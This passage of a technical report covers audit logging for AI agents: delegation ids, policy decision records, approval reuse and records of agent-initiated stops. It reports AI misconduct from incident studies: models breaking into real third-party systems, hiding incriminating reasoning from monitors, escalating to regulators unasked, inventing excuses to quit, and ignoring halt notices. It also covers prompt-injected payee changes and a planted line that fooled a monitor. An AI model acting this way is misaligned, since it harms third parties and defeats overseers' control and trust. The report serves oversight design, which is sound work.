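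The detection figures need more caution because the same two people designed the faults, the record format and the baseline. Each type of fault matches something their format was built to capture, so the format could be expected to do well. The test doesn't cover faults that nobody had thought of, and they acknowledge that the system still needs evaluation on live production workloads.

The 35.0% also depends on the detection rule as much as on the spans, because a span doesn't flag anything by itself. The baseline lacked lasting records of approval, so it flagged privileged actions that someone had approved. A more lenient rule would have raised fewer false alarms and might have caught fewer faults. The opt-in prompts and arguments could have exposed some of the faults, but Shah and Kathrotia don't specify whether the baseline spans included them.

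The false-alarm rate of zero is also uncertain. If the 120 benign runs were a random sample of real work, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, or 25 false alarms per thousand runs. The firmer finding is that the baseline failed because of the missing fields that Nian and colleagues described.

### Whose authority a step used

The invoice lineage records that the agent's authority came from the accounts manager. The parent-child links in a normal trace can't show this, because they record only which step started which.

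Suppose the accounts and purchasing offices use the same agent, but only purchasing, which uses it to update supplier records, is allowed to change bank details. While the agent is working on jobs for both offices, the trace shows `change_payee` beneath `invoke_agent`. The call was authorised only if the agent made it for purchasing, but the span looks the same whichever office it was for.

Mishra and Sharad (2026) treat this as a general problem in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. They use "delegation" to mean a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent, whereas Shah and Kathrotia use it to mean handing a task to a sub-agent. One grant can cover many traces, for example when the agent retries a job, and one trace can contain steps taken under several grants.

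They prove that nobody can, in general, recover the grants from ordinary telemetry. Any set of events can be divided between two delegations in two different ways. If no recorded field depends on the delegation, both divisions produce the same telemetry, so the telemetry can't show which is right. This is close to true by definition, but it means that cleverer analysis of the same traces can't always solve the problem.

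The paper's six-event example doesn't work as printed. It compares grouping the events by trace with grouping them by tool, but the events on Google Drive are exactly the events in the first trace, so the two groupings are identical. Moving one Drive event to the other trace would fix this, and the proof doesn't rely on the example.

Mishra and Sharad propose recording an agent's authority when it acts. A gateway, which is software between the agent and its tools, gives each grant of authority a `delegation_id` and ties it to an authenticated person or service. Every event carries that id, the time, the person, the agent, the tool and a standard verb such as "read" or "share". If the agent passes authority to a sub-agent, the new grant gets its own id and a `delegation_parent_id` that points to the original. An event without a known grant gets an "unbound" mark, so an auditor won't confuse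 a missing id with an action that needed none.

If the trace of the sub-agent that read forty emails lost its link to the main run, the parent id would still connect its events to the invoice job. Mishra and Sharad make the parent id optional, but a search for everything done under a grant and the grants derived from it depends on that field, so an operator who uses sub-agents should make it compulsory. Shah and Kathrotia's record also includes the permissions passed to the sub-agent, so the harness can check that they don't exceed those of the agent that started it.

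In a small trial, the extra fields added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad also report perfect reconstruction of delegations for events that pass through the gateway, but they acknowledge that the design guarantees this result, because the gateway writes the answer into each event. The gateway doesn't record calls that bypass it. A delegation id also doesn't show whether anyone wanted the action. A payee change prompted by a fraudulent email would carry the accounts manager's id, just as the six legitimate payments do.

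### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out some reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. This text may not accurately explain why the agent acted as it did.

The AgentTrace design by AlSayyad and colleagues shows how an operator can store an agent's reasoning. One of its three kinds of record is for reasoning and holds prompts, replies and any plans or working that the software can extract. Every record has a time, a trace id and a span id, so an investigator can match a passage of reasoning to the tool call that followed it. AgentTrace can separate the reasoning from the reply only when the model marks it off, for example with tags. Without markers, it logs no separate reasoning, so the absence of logged reasoning doesn't mean that the model did none.

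Such text could help the company distinguish two problems that look the same in the invoice agent's lineage record but need different fixes. "The supplier has moved banks, so I should update the account before paying" would suggest that the agent took the email for honest business news. "The message instructs me to change the account" would suggest that it was following a stranger's orders.

But the model generates the text, just as it generates the tool call, and the text may not describe what caused the call. The model may leave out the input that mattered, or give a tidy explanation for a choice that had another cause. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have ordinary code in the harness write the records.

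OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do under such instructions rather than how often it does so in ordinary work. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

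Some researchers expected this sort of difficulty. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Fortune (2026) reports a further worry about Astra, a looped Transformer that can repeat some of its internal computation before it produces any text. The experts Fortune quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until humans could not follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

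Operators can still keep the reasoning if they label it as the model's own account and check it against the other records. If the invoice agent's reasoning included "the accounts manager has confirmed the new details", the auditor could search prompt 15 for that confirmation. If it were missing, the auditor would know that the stated reason was false, but not what the real reason was. The auditor could also run the same step several times with the email removed from the stored prompt. If the outputs no longer included a request to change the payee, that would be better evidence of the email's influence than anything in the model's reasoning.

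## Policy decision records and how an auditor uses them

The model's account of why it asked for a new payee may be wrong, but the refusal came from a rule in ordinary code. The software can therefore record exactly which rule ran, what facts it used and what the result was. This log entry is called a policy decision record.

### From proposed call to outcome

An enforcement point is a place in the harness or a gateway where software can stop a tool call before it runs. AWS sells a gateway that checks each action outside the agent's own code, so the check works the same way however a developer built the agent. Some agents have no enforcement point. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that MCP has no built-in step for checking a policy before a call runs.

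At invoice 7, the check works as follows:

1. The model requests `change_payee` with supplier 7 and a new account number.
2. The harness holds the call and looks up the facts the rule needs, here the permissions that the accounts manager gave the agent.
3. A policy engine, which is a program that evaluates rules, applies the rule "deny a payee change unless the permissions cover bank details".
4. The engine returns "deny".
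5. The harness doesn't send the call, and passes the refusal to the model.

The policy engine needs the arguments as well as the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program should run. Setting that number to zero shuts the program down. In the *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests, every call that breaks a policy uses a permitted tool, so a guard that checks only tool names can't catch any of them. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the argument values by default.

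A policy can change a call as well as allow or deny it, for example by lowering a payment to the invoice total. The record then needs the arguments from before and after the change, or an auditor will think the model's original call had the lower amount. A policy can also end the run, which is an external stop and needs a different record from a stop the agent initiates.

The remaining outcome is to hold the call for a human. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that can allow, block or hold each tool call. It extracts all the text from the call's arguments, searches it for 22 patterns typical of attacks, and then applies the operator's policies. If it holds a call, the agent pauses completely for up to five minutes while a reviewer looks at the tool, its arguments and the warning signs.

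In their tests, the firewall blocked all 48 attacks, flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The attacks used known techniques, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the firewall would block new ones. A change of payee contains only a supplier and an account number, with no suspicious code, so the company would still need its own rule against it. The firewall also can't stop calls that bypass its interception code. Nian and colleagues use these results as evidence that such records are practical, but two of the three people who built the firewall co-wrote that paper.

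### Whether the decision took effect

A record that a policy denied a call doesn't prove that the call never ran. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source policy engine, returns decisions to other programs, which are responsible for enforcing them. According to OPA's *Decision Logs*, each log entry holds the decision that OPA returned. No field records what the other program did next. If a bug made the agent's harness ignore denials, OPA's log would look the same.

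AWS's *API GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a log-only mode in which the policy engine records whether it would have allowed each call but doesn't enforce the decision. AWS also lets a company run a single new policy in this mode beside its active ones, which is a sensible way to try out a rule. An auditor who doesn't know that a decision was log-only could count a payment that went through as one the policy stopped.

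The mode can also affect where the decision appears. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a developer's test with log entries from December 2025. Allowed and denied calls looked the same in the ordinary logs, so the developer had to check the traces. AWS's documentation now says these results can be found in both traces and metrics.

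A call may also go through without any check. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a different system from the firewall of the same name. It treats a call as out of scope if the system has no stored description of the tool. These calls need their own value in the decision record, such as "not evaluated", because "allowed" would suggest that a rule had approved them.

### Replaying rules on incomplete records

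Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well rules work on the records that researchers already have. They didn't run any agents, but used MonPoly, an existing program that checks rules about the order and timing of events, on recorded runs from three public collections, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. Their study is the original source of a figure that Shah and Kathrotia cite.

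Five general rules each require approval before a risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. The rules flagged 347 of STAC's 483 attacks (71.8%) and 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo (70.1%). But they also flagged 36 of the 123 AgentDojo runs that contained no attack (29.3%). With so few harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%.

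The contents of the records help explain the false alarms. Only 6 of the STAC attacks, 2 of R-Judge's 571 records and none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval. No collection had real timestamps. If the records contain no approvals, a rule that payments need approval flags every payment. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

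The researchers then tried a more specific rule for bank transfers, which flags a transfer to payee *p* when

transfer(*p*) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(*p*).

The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier time", so the rule flags a transfer unless the payee appeared earlier in the account data. It raised false alarms in 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, down from 11 with the general payment rule, but it also caught fewer attacks (70.0%, down from 79.2%).

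This rule is the naive source check mentioned earlier. One planted line that looked like account data made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had flagged. The researchers fixed this by trusting a payee only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then never worked, and the monitor flagged as many attacks and as many harmless runs as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

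Kekatos and colleagues blame the false alarms on the records rather than the method of checking, but their evidence only partly supports this. AgentDojo gives the agent one message from the user and then lets it work alone, so the user can never approve a specific action. Even perfect records would contain no approvals, and the general rules would flag the same runs. In τ-bench, a benchmark where users talk to the agent throughout, 52.5% of 1,980 runs had explicit permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench has no attacks, so the researchers couldn't measure how well the rules separate attacks from normal work when approvals exist.

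One recommendation is to record twelve fields for each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval id, session id, the state before, the state after, and whether the source is trusted. The approval id is useful only if the agent has a step where someone can approve the action.

### What a decision record should contain

The twelve fields let someone judge an action later. A policy decision record describes a judgment that software has already made, so it also needs the policy version, the rule and the decision. Existing products record different parts of this information, and the table compares OPA's log with the one in Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, which documents an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems.

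| Field | Open Policy Agent | Microsoft's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action and arguments | If the calling program supplies them | Tool name and input |
| Principal (on whose authority) | If the calling program supplies it | Agent's name and id only |
| Facts looked up | Input, and saved results of some outside lookups | No separate field |
| Policy version | Yes | Not listed |
| Rule matched | If the rules have ids | Not listed |
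| Decision | Yes | Human approvals and rejections |
| Approver | If the calling program supplies it | Not listed |
| Time | Yes | Yes |
| What the tool returned | No | Yes |
| Times the approval was used | If the calling program supplies it | Not listed |

OPA's log is better for finding out why a policy allowed a call, and Microsoft's for finding out what happened next. A company that combines the two kinds of record could log the refusal at invoice 7 like this:

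```
decision d-107
  requested / decided    10:42:00.104 / 10:42:00.112
  trace, span            4f1c…, execute_tool change_payee
  agent                  invoice-agent, version 12
  principal              accounts manager, for the invoice job
  action                 change_payee
  arguments              supplier 7, new account (keyed hash 3ac1…)
  facts looked up        may read invoices and email,
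                         may pay the 12 listed invoices
  policy version         payments policy, revision 31
  rule matched           payee-change
  mode                   enforced
  decision               deny
  approval               none

outcome of d-107
  10:42:00.115           call not sent, refusal returned to model
```

The harness records each decision before acting on it and adds the outcome afterwards. If the harness crashes in between, the auditor will find a decision without an outcome and know to check whether the call ran. Microsoft's agent similarly logs the start and end of each tool call as two events with a shared ID.

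The record holds a hash of the account number so that most readers can't see the number. An ordinary hash would give little protection, because an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values and a computer can quickly try them all. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a keyed hash for such identifiers, because nobody can try the values this way without the secret key.

When no rule matches a call, the record should show that explicitly in the rule field, since an empty field could also mean that the software failed to record the rule. AWS's engine denies any call that no policy permits, and the denial in Classmethod's test gave the reason as "no determining policies".

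### Approvals that work more than once

A harness may turn a human's approval into a single-use token, a code that permits one call. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study showing that this doesn't limit the approval itself to one use. If an agent retries a step, changes its plan or resumes after a crash, the harness can obtain a new token for the same approval.

Suppose the accounts manager phones the supplier, confirms the details and approves the $9,400 payment. The harness sends the payment but crashes before it saves the bank's reply. After restarting, it finds an approved invoice with no record of payment, gets a new token and pays again. Each payment had a valid approval and a previously unused token, so neither looks wrong on its own.

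To prevent this, the service that issues tokens should count how often each approval has been used. It should store the count outside the prompt and session history, because a rollback can erase those. It should increase the count when it issues the token, since waiting until the payment is confirmed would leave the count at zero after the crash. The drawback is that a failed payment also uses up the approval, so the manager may have to approve the payment again.

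The approval should also be tied to the exact payee and amount, as Kekatos and colleagues propose. Otherwise, the agent could get permission to pay $9,400 to the supplier's old account and use it to pay the account in the email instead.

### Why allowed actions must be in the log

Companies can save storage by logging only refusals. OPA's documentation shows how to drop entries for allowed requests and how to set a per-second limit above which OPA discards further entries.

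An auditor needs records of allowed calls as well as refusals. The number of refusals means little without the total number of decisions. Thirty refusals in a month are 10% of 300 calls but only 0.1% of 30,000. Refusals can show an auditor that a rule was too strict, but the auditor has to check the allowed calls to find violations that a rule missed.

Storage is rarely a good reason to leave out records of allowed calls. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, the average record of an action took 711 bytes, with long content stored elsewhere. At that size, a million of these records would take about 0.7 gigabytes a day if the system allowed a million calls daily.

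### Comparing decisions with effects

The auditor first checks the decisions against records from the systems the agent can change. For the invoice run, the bank's ledger should contain six payments matching the six allowed `pay_invoice` calls, and the supplier database should show no change to supplier 7's account. The auditor should get the ledger from the bank, not from the operator. Matching is easier if the harness includes the decision id in the payment reference.

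| Decision log | Target system | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | No effect | The call failed, or the harness crashed before sending it |
| Denied | Effect | The policy was in log-only mode, the harness ignored it, or someone else made the change |
| No decision | Effect | The call bypassed the enforcement point, or the log lost the entry |
| One approval | Two effects | The harness reused the approval |

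Calls that bypass the enforcement point are the hardest to find, because they leave nothing in its log. For example, an agent that can run shell commands might contact the payment service directly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* addresses this with a second check at the server that carries out the changes. The gateway has more information about the agent's task, but the agent can't bypass the server. A second check in the payment service would also give the auditor another log to compare with the gateway's.

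### Re-running old decisions

The auditor can also load revision 31 of the payments policy, give it the recorded input and see whether it still returns "deny". OPA's log has a field for the policy revision but doesn't contain the rules, so this check works only if the company has kept the old policy files.

To replay a decision, the engine also needs the facts as they were at the time. If a rule looks up which suppliers have recently changed banks, today's list may give a different answer. OPA can save the results of such lookups for replay, but it drops them if the log entry becomes too large. Operators can also remove sensitive fields from the log, which may leave a rule with nothing to check. OPA lists the removed fields, so the auditor can distinguish decisions that can't be tested from those that fail.

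If an auditor reruns a recorded decision and gets a different result, the log may have the wrong policy version or lack an input, or someone may have changed the record. The same result shows that the engine applied the stated rule correctly, but not that the rule was good, because a bad rule will give the same bad answer each time.

### Looking for violations among the allowed actions

The auditor can look for violations that a rule missed by picking allowed calls at random and asking someone who knows the company's intentions to judge them. The sample needs to be fairly large. If the reviewer finds no violations in 300 calls, the true rate could still be about 1% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean about 300 violations in a month with 30,000 allowed calls. If one call in a thousand is a violation, a sample of 300 will contain none 74% of the time.

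Besides sampling calls, the auditor should check every call in the riskiest groups, such as payments to accounts the company has never used. The sample should include each call's arguments and the relevant facts, because a reviewer who sees only the tool's name will miss the kind of violations that *AgentPolicyForge* tests.

Some violations are visible only across several calls. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example of a rule that lets a user named John process refunds below $500. If John's agent made three $450 refunds to the same customer, each would pass, even though they total $1,350. Other violations are omissions, such as not telling the accounts manager about an invoice the agent skipped. These leave no decision record because there was no tool call. In one test of coding agents that Shah and Kathrotia cite, omissions were more common than forbidden actions. Auditors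 should therefore sample some complete runs as well as single calls.

### Reviewing approvals and overrides

People can approve a held call, make an exception to a rule or switch a policy to log-only mode. Any of these can let through an action that the policy would normally stop, so the auditor needs to know who allowed it, why and for how long. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends recording approvals and waivers as separate events, with their reasons and limits. The paper covers decisions such as whether to release a model, but the same approach works for tool calls.

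For each approval, the auditor should check that the approver had the authority to give it and that the action matched what they approved. Knowing how long the approver took also helps. If a manager approved 200 payments at two seconds each, they probably didn't check the account numbers. The record should separate a human's refusal from a request that timed out because nobody answered.

Exceptions need regular review because they often outlast the problem that led to them. All six false alarms in Yuan and colleagues' test were ordinary database queries with an "OR" condition, which also appears in some attacks. The researchers suggest making exceptions for particular tools, which would stop the false alarms but could also let a real attack through on one of those tools.

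### What a high number of refusals means

The number of blocked actions can mislead managers who use it as a measure of safety, because a high number can have several causes. The control may be stopping real attacks, the rule may be blocking normal work, or the agent may keep trying things it shouldn't. Based on the AgentDojo result, a company that enforced the five general rules on similar banking tasks would block at least one action in about four out of five harmless runs.

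Suppose the company's policies refuse 300 calls in a month. Of these, 240 come from a faulty rule that rejects supplier names with accents, and another 45 come from a single run in which the agent kept repeating the same refused call. Only 15 involve suspicious requests for new bank details. An auditor who attributed all 300 refusals to the fraud control would overstate its activity by a factor of twenty.

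The auditor can separate these cases by grouping the refusals in the decision records by rule, run and agent version. A person can then judge a sample from each group. If refusals rise after a policy change while the agent stays the same, the new policy is the likely cause. If the company changed both at once, the auditor can run inputs recorded before the change through the new policy and see how many more it refuses than the old policy did. This gives only a rough answer, because a live agent may try something else after a refusal, and the old records don't include those calls.

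A month with no refusals also needs checking, because the enforcement point may have stopped working. The company can regularly repeat the test refusal it uses to check its traces, and look for both the decision record and the span.

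## Recording the event when an agent stops itself

After the policy refused the change of payee, the invoice agent ended the run and asked for help. It could instead have looked for another way to make the change or moved on to invoice 8. The policy decision record covers only the refusal, so the harness needs to write a separate record of the stop.

### Which endings count

In an agent-initiated stop, the agent ends or pauses its run before completing the task and takes no further action. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) defines a "safe stop" in much the same way, as one where the agent declares the task infeasible or escalates to a human and then does nothing more. Other events can look similar in a log.

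| Event | Who or what decides | Effect on the run | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-initiated stop | The agent | Ends or pauses | The agent reports unfinished work or asks a question, and no actions follow |
| Normal finish | The agent | Ends | The target system shows that the work is complete |
| False claim of completion | The agent | Ends | The agent reports success, but the target system shows unfinished work |
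| Policy denial | A rule outside the model | Usually continues | A policy decision record |
| Human interruption | A person | Ends or pauses | An interrupt command from a known user |
| Exhausted budget | A limit on turns, time or money | Ends | A counter at its limit |
| Crash | Nobody | Ends | An error, or no final entry at all |
| Provider's safety filter | Software at the model's provider | Depends on the filter | A notice from the provider |

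Among events that don't meet the definition, a false claim of completion comes closest. If the invoice agent paid six suppliers and wrote "all twelve invoices are paid", it would have ended its own run before completing the task, but it would not have told anyone that work remained. Bouke puts unverified claims of completion in a separate category, even when a test environment accepts them as the end of the run.

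Bouke also keeps exhausted budgets separate from stops. If an agent runs out of turns at step 50, nobody knows whether it would have stopped, finished or broken a rule at step 51, so recording the run as a stop would credit the agent with a decision it never made.

A policy denial and a safety filter can both block an action, but they may affect the run differently. Anthropic describes one safeguard of each kind. In the auto mode of Claude Code, its coding agent, the run continues after a classifier denies a tool call, but three denials in a row bring up a dialog for the user. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which look for hacking, can end the session after one flagged turn. Ending the session this way would be an external stop, even if the agent had been about to ask a question.

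### Hard cases

An agent may stop only after it has done harm. In one of several incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, an internal research model was working on a hacking exercise that a configuration error had connected to the real internet. The model gained access to a third party's system, realised that the system was real, and ended its attack. This was an agent-initiated stop, but recording the run as safe would hide the break-in. Bouke's model treats the first out-of-scope effect as the end of the run and puts any later stop in a separate field, so the record shows both.

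Anthropic also reran the model from points in the transcript, and it continued the attack in most reruns. One recorded stop is therefore weak evidence that an agent would stop again in the same situation.

An agent can exceed its authority by escalating. Bouke discusses a 2025 test in which a Claude model contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative, and counts this as an out-of-scope effect because the operator hadn't approved it. By the same rule, the invoice agent may ask the accounts manager about a suspicious email but may not report the supplier to the police.

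An agent may take no further action itself while its sub-agents keep working. Suppose the invoice agent had handed invoices 8 to 12 to a sub-agent, then asked its question about invoice 7 at 10:42. If the sub-agent went on paying suppliers until 10:50, the main agent would have paused at 10:42, but the run would not have stopped then. The harness should log the question when it arrives, and log the stop only once every sub-agent has finished or the harness has halted it.

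An agent can also decline part of a task and finish the rest, for example by leaving invoice 7 unpaid and then paying the other five. The harness should record the declined payment against the invoice, because a count of stopped runs would miss it.

### Zero further commands

An agent can announce that it is stopping and then carry on, so the harness has to check its tool calls as well as its messages. Munirathinam (2026) measured the two separately in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After its first or second command, it received a halt notice telling it to issue no more commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. It counted as stopped only if it ran no further commands. A second score recorded whether its final message mentioned the halt.

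None of the 40 runs with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped. In 20 runs, the notice arrived in the output of a command, and no final message mentioned it. In the other 20, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and every final message mentioned it. In both groups, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the notice, which was roughly the rest of the task. Anyone who read only the final messages could have mistaken the second group for 20 successful halts.

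The result depends on the model. With the same server and the notice in a command's output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and the study tested whether agents obey an outside request, not whether they stop on their own initiative. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the invoice agent, but the test of zero further commands works equally well for a stop that an agent initiates.

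Munirathinam also tried enforcing the halt with harness code that ended the loop as soon as the notice appeared in a tool's result. On a simulated task with six models, this stopped all 120 runs, compared with 28 of 120 (23%) when the agents had to comply on their own. Munirathinam acknowledges that the 120 out of 120 result follows from the design, because the model never gets another turn. A harness can likewise enforce an agent's own decision to stop by refusing any later tool calls.

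Some actions may legitimately finish after a stop. A model can request several tool calls in one reply, and one may already be running when the stop takes effect. Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt notices also lets an agent complete the minimal step needed to leave the system in a safe state. For a database agent, that might mean closing a half-finished transaction, which the strict test would count as a failure to stop. The record should list each later action separately so that a reviewer can tell clean-up steps from actions that should not have happened, such as another payment.

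If an agent obeys a halt notice, it ends its own run, but at someone else's request. The harness should record this as an external stop that the agent carried out. Otherwise, a company that sends many halt notices would seem to have unusually cautious agents.

### What the finish reason leaves out

Every model call in a trace can have a finish reason, but in OpenTelemetry's conventions it describes only that call's reply, not why the run ended. The invoice agent's last finish reason would be `stop` whether it had paid all twelve invoices, asked about invoice 7 or falsely claimed to be done.

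The model's last reply can't contain an external cause either, because the model produced it before the run ended. If a run hits its turn limit, or the harness crashes during a payment, that reply was probably an ordinary request for a tool, with the same finish reason as every earlier tool request in the run.

Two other fields on OpenTelemetry's agent span, the error type and the span's status, are for errors, so they don't fit an agent that pauses to ask a sensible question. None of the agent-span attributes described earlier records why a run ended. Because OpenTelemetry's definitions are still changing, a company should check the current version before adding its own field.

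### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on the reasons for stops in Claude Code. The researchers took 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions from interactive sessions, then had Claude identify the reason for each stop and group similar reasons.

| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
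| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was too slow, had hung or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clear up an unclear or unfinished request | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
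| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

The shares for Claude's stops add up to 92%. They are probably shares of the turns that ended in a stop, because if they were shares of all turns, at most 8% of the sample would have ended with the work finished. In that case, they show how common each reason was among the stops, but not how often Claude stops.

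Most of these stops are a normal part of working with someone. Requests for access or approval, the two reasons closest to the invoice agent's, make up 23%. An auditor who counted all stops together would mostly be counting questions about how to write software. The record needs a field for what triggered the stop, so the auditor can pick out the stops that concern authority. Records of interruptions need the same field, because many interruptions had nothing to do with a mistake by the agent.

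Anthropic reports that Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than humans interrupt it, and that its pauses increase faster than human interruptions as tasks get harder. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. CFA UK, in a repost of the study's summary, instead uses "more than twice as often" to compare Claude Code's pauses with human interruptions, so the figure is ambiguous when quoted without its comparison.

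The study has several limitations. Claude did the classification, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They merged some closely related groups, and the list of reasons isn't exhaustive. The data covers one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before making changes, may also affect the results, according to Anthropic. Some of the 35% may therefore reflect how the product works more than Claude's uncertainty.

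Anthropic could do this study because it runs Claude Code itself. When other companies' agents call its models, it cannot reliably group the separate requests into sessions. If the invoice agent used one of those models, Anthropic would receive 16 model calls and could not reliably tell that they belonged to one run. The company running the agent has that information in its own harness, so the harness should write the stop event.

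### Stops that the harness didn't honour

An agent's attempt to stop itself can fail. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a hacking exercise. According to Infosecurity Magazine, which quotes Anthropic's account, the model gave the target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognised this and tried to abort with a command, but the command failed because the evaluation harness was misconfigured.

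Bouke also quotes Anthropic as saying that the model "attempted to give up seven more times". The run continued, and the model then broke into real third-party systems through an internet connection that was supposed to be closed. This suggests that a working abort command might have prevented the break-in, but Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of the incident.

A log with a single field for "stopped" would say "no" for this run, as it would for an agent that never tried to stop. The two cases need different fixes. An agent that never tries may need different training or instructions, while the Opus run needed a repaired harness. Bouke therefore separates the probability *q* that an agent attempts to stop at a given step from the probability *g* that it actually stops there. If *r* is the share of attempts that the harness honours, then

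*g* = *q* × *r*.

In the Opus run, the agent tried to stop at least eight times and the harness acted on none of the attempts, so *r* was zero. *g* would also have been zero, however willing the agent was to stop. The report on this run was the only one of the 22 incident reports Bouke reviewed that showed whether the agent had a way to stop.

The harness should log an agent's attempt to stop itself even if the stop command fails. A harness that logs a stop only when it shuts down the run would have logged nothing in this case. As with policy decisions, it should log the attempt first and add the result afterwards. An operator could then notice an attempt without a result while the run is still going.

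### A proposed stop event

The event proposed here isn't part of any published standard. It combines Bouke's distinction between attempted and honoured stops with Munirathinam's check for later commands, and adds the details an auditor of the invoice run would need.

| Field | What it holds | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What led to the stop, from a fixed list: refusal, missing access, unclear request, choice of approach, impossible task, other | Harness |
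| Stated reason | The agent's own explanation | Model |
| Step | The run, the model call and the time | Harness |
| Pending action | What the agent was trying to do, and the work left undone | Harness |
| Effects already made | Changes in the world since the run began, including any outside the agent's authorisation | Harness, checked against the target systems |
| Stop attempted and honoured | The time of each attempt, whether the loop ended, and any later actions | Harness |
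| Notified | Who received the message, and when | Messaging system |
| Resolution | Who responded, what they decided, and any run that continued the work | Added later |

The record keeps the trigger and the stated reason separate because the agent's explanation may be wrong. Anthropic searched Claude Mythos 5's training episodes for biased reasoning and flagged a few percent of them. In 18.6% of those, the model had made up an excuse to give up. In one example, it called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway. If the harness copied the trigger from the agent's message, such a run would look like an honest stop on an impossible task. The harness can often find the trigger in its own records, such as a refusal just before the stop. If it can't, recording "other" is better than guessing.

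The harness also has to detect that the agent has stopped. The most reliable way is to give the agent a stop tool, which it calls with a reason and a question. The call is easy to log, and the harness can block the other tools when it receives the call. But agents may still end a run with an ordinary message, as the invoice agent did, so the harness also needs a second method, such as comparing the task with the work done. If only six of twelve invoices have been paid, a reply without a tool call can't be a normal finish, although someone still has to check whether the agent reported the unfinished work.

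Searching the message for words such as "stop" is less reliable. An early version of Munirathinam's scoring counted any mention of "recuse" as an acknowledgement of the halt. The test account's name contained that word, so it counted an acknowledgement in a run that had received no halt notice. An invoice agent could cause the same error by mentioning a stopped cheque.

For the invoice run, the event would look like this:

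```
stop event s-1
  run                    4f1c…, invoice-agent, version 12
  ending                 agent-initiated stop, waiting for an answer
  recognised by          reply without a tool call, 6 of 12 invoices
                         paid, message asks a question
  trigger                refusal, decision d-107 (change_payee)
  stated reason          "An email asks me to change supplier 7's bank
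                         account. I can't tell if it is genuine."
  step                   model call 16, 10:42:06
  pending action         change of payee: denied
                         invoice 7, $9,400: not paid
                         invoices 8 to 12: not started
  effects already made   6 payments, for invoices 1 to 6
                         outside authorisation: none
  stop attempted         10:42:06
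  stop honoured          yes, loop ended 10:42:06
  later actions          none, no sub-agents running
  notified               accounts manager, 10:42:07

resolution of s-1
  14:20   accounts manager phoned supplier 7 on the number on file:
          no change of bank
  14:25   new run 8b02… started, invoices 7 to 12, existing accounts
```

The event refers to decision d-107 instead of copying it, so an auditor can trace the stop to the rule behind the refusal. Without the list of effects, the second run might start again at invoice 1 and pay six suppliers twice.

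The harness adds the resolution as a new entry and leaves the original event unchanged, so the auditor can see what the accounts manager knew at 10:42 and that the answer took more than three and a half hours. If no resolution appears, the agent may have stopped correctly, but nobody acted on its message and six suppliers are still unpaid.

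## What stop rates measure, and what they do not

The company can count stop events once the harness records them. Suppose the invoice agent stopped itself in 5% of its runs in September and 6.5% in October. The accounts manager can't tell from these figures whether the agent improved, because a stop rate also depends on how hard the tasks were and how long the harness let the agent keep trying.

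### Competing ways for a run to end

Bouke treats a run as a series of up to *K* attempts. The run ends as soon as the agent completes the task within its authority, stops safely, or causes an out-of-scope effect.

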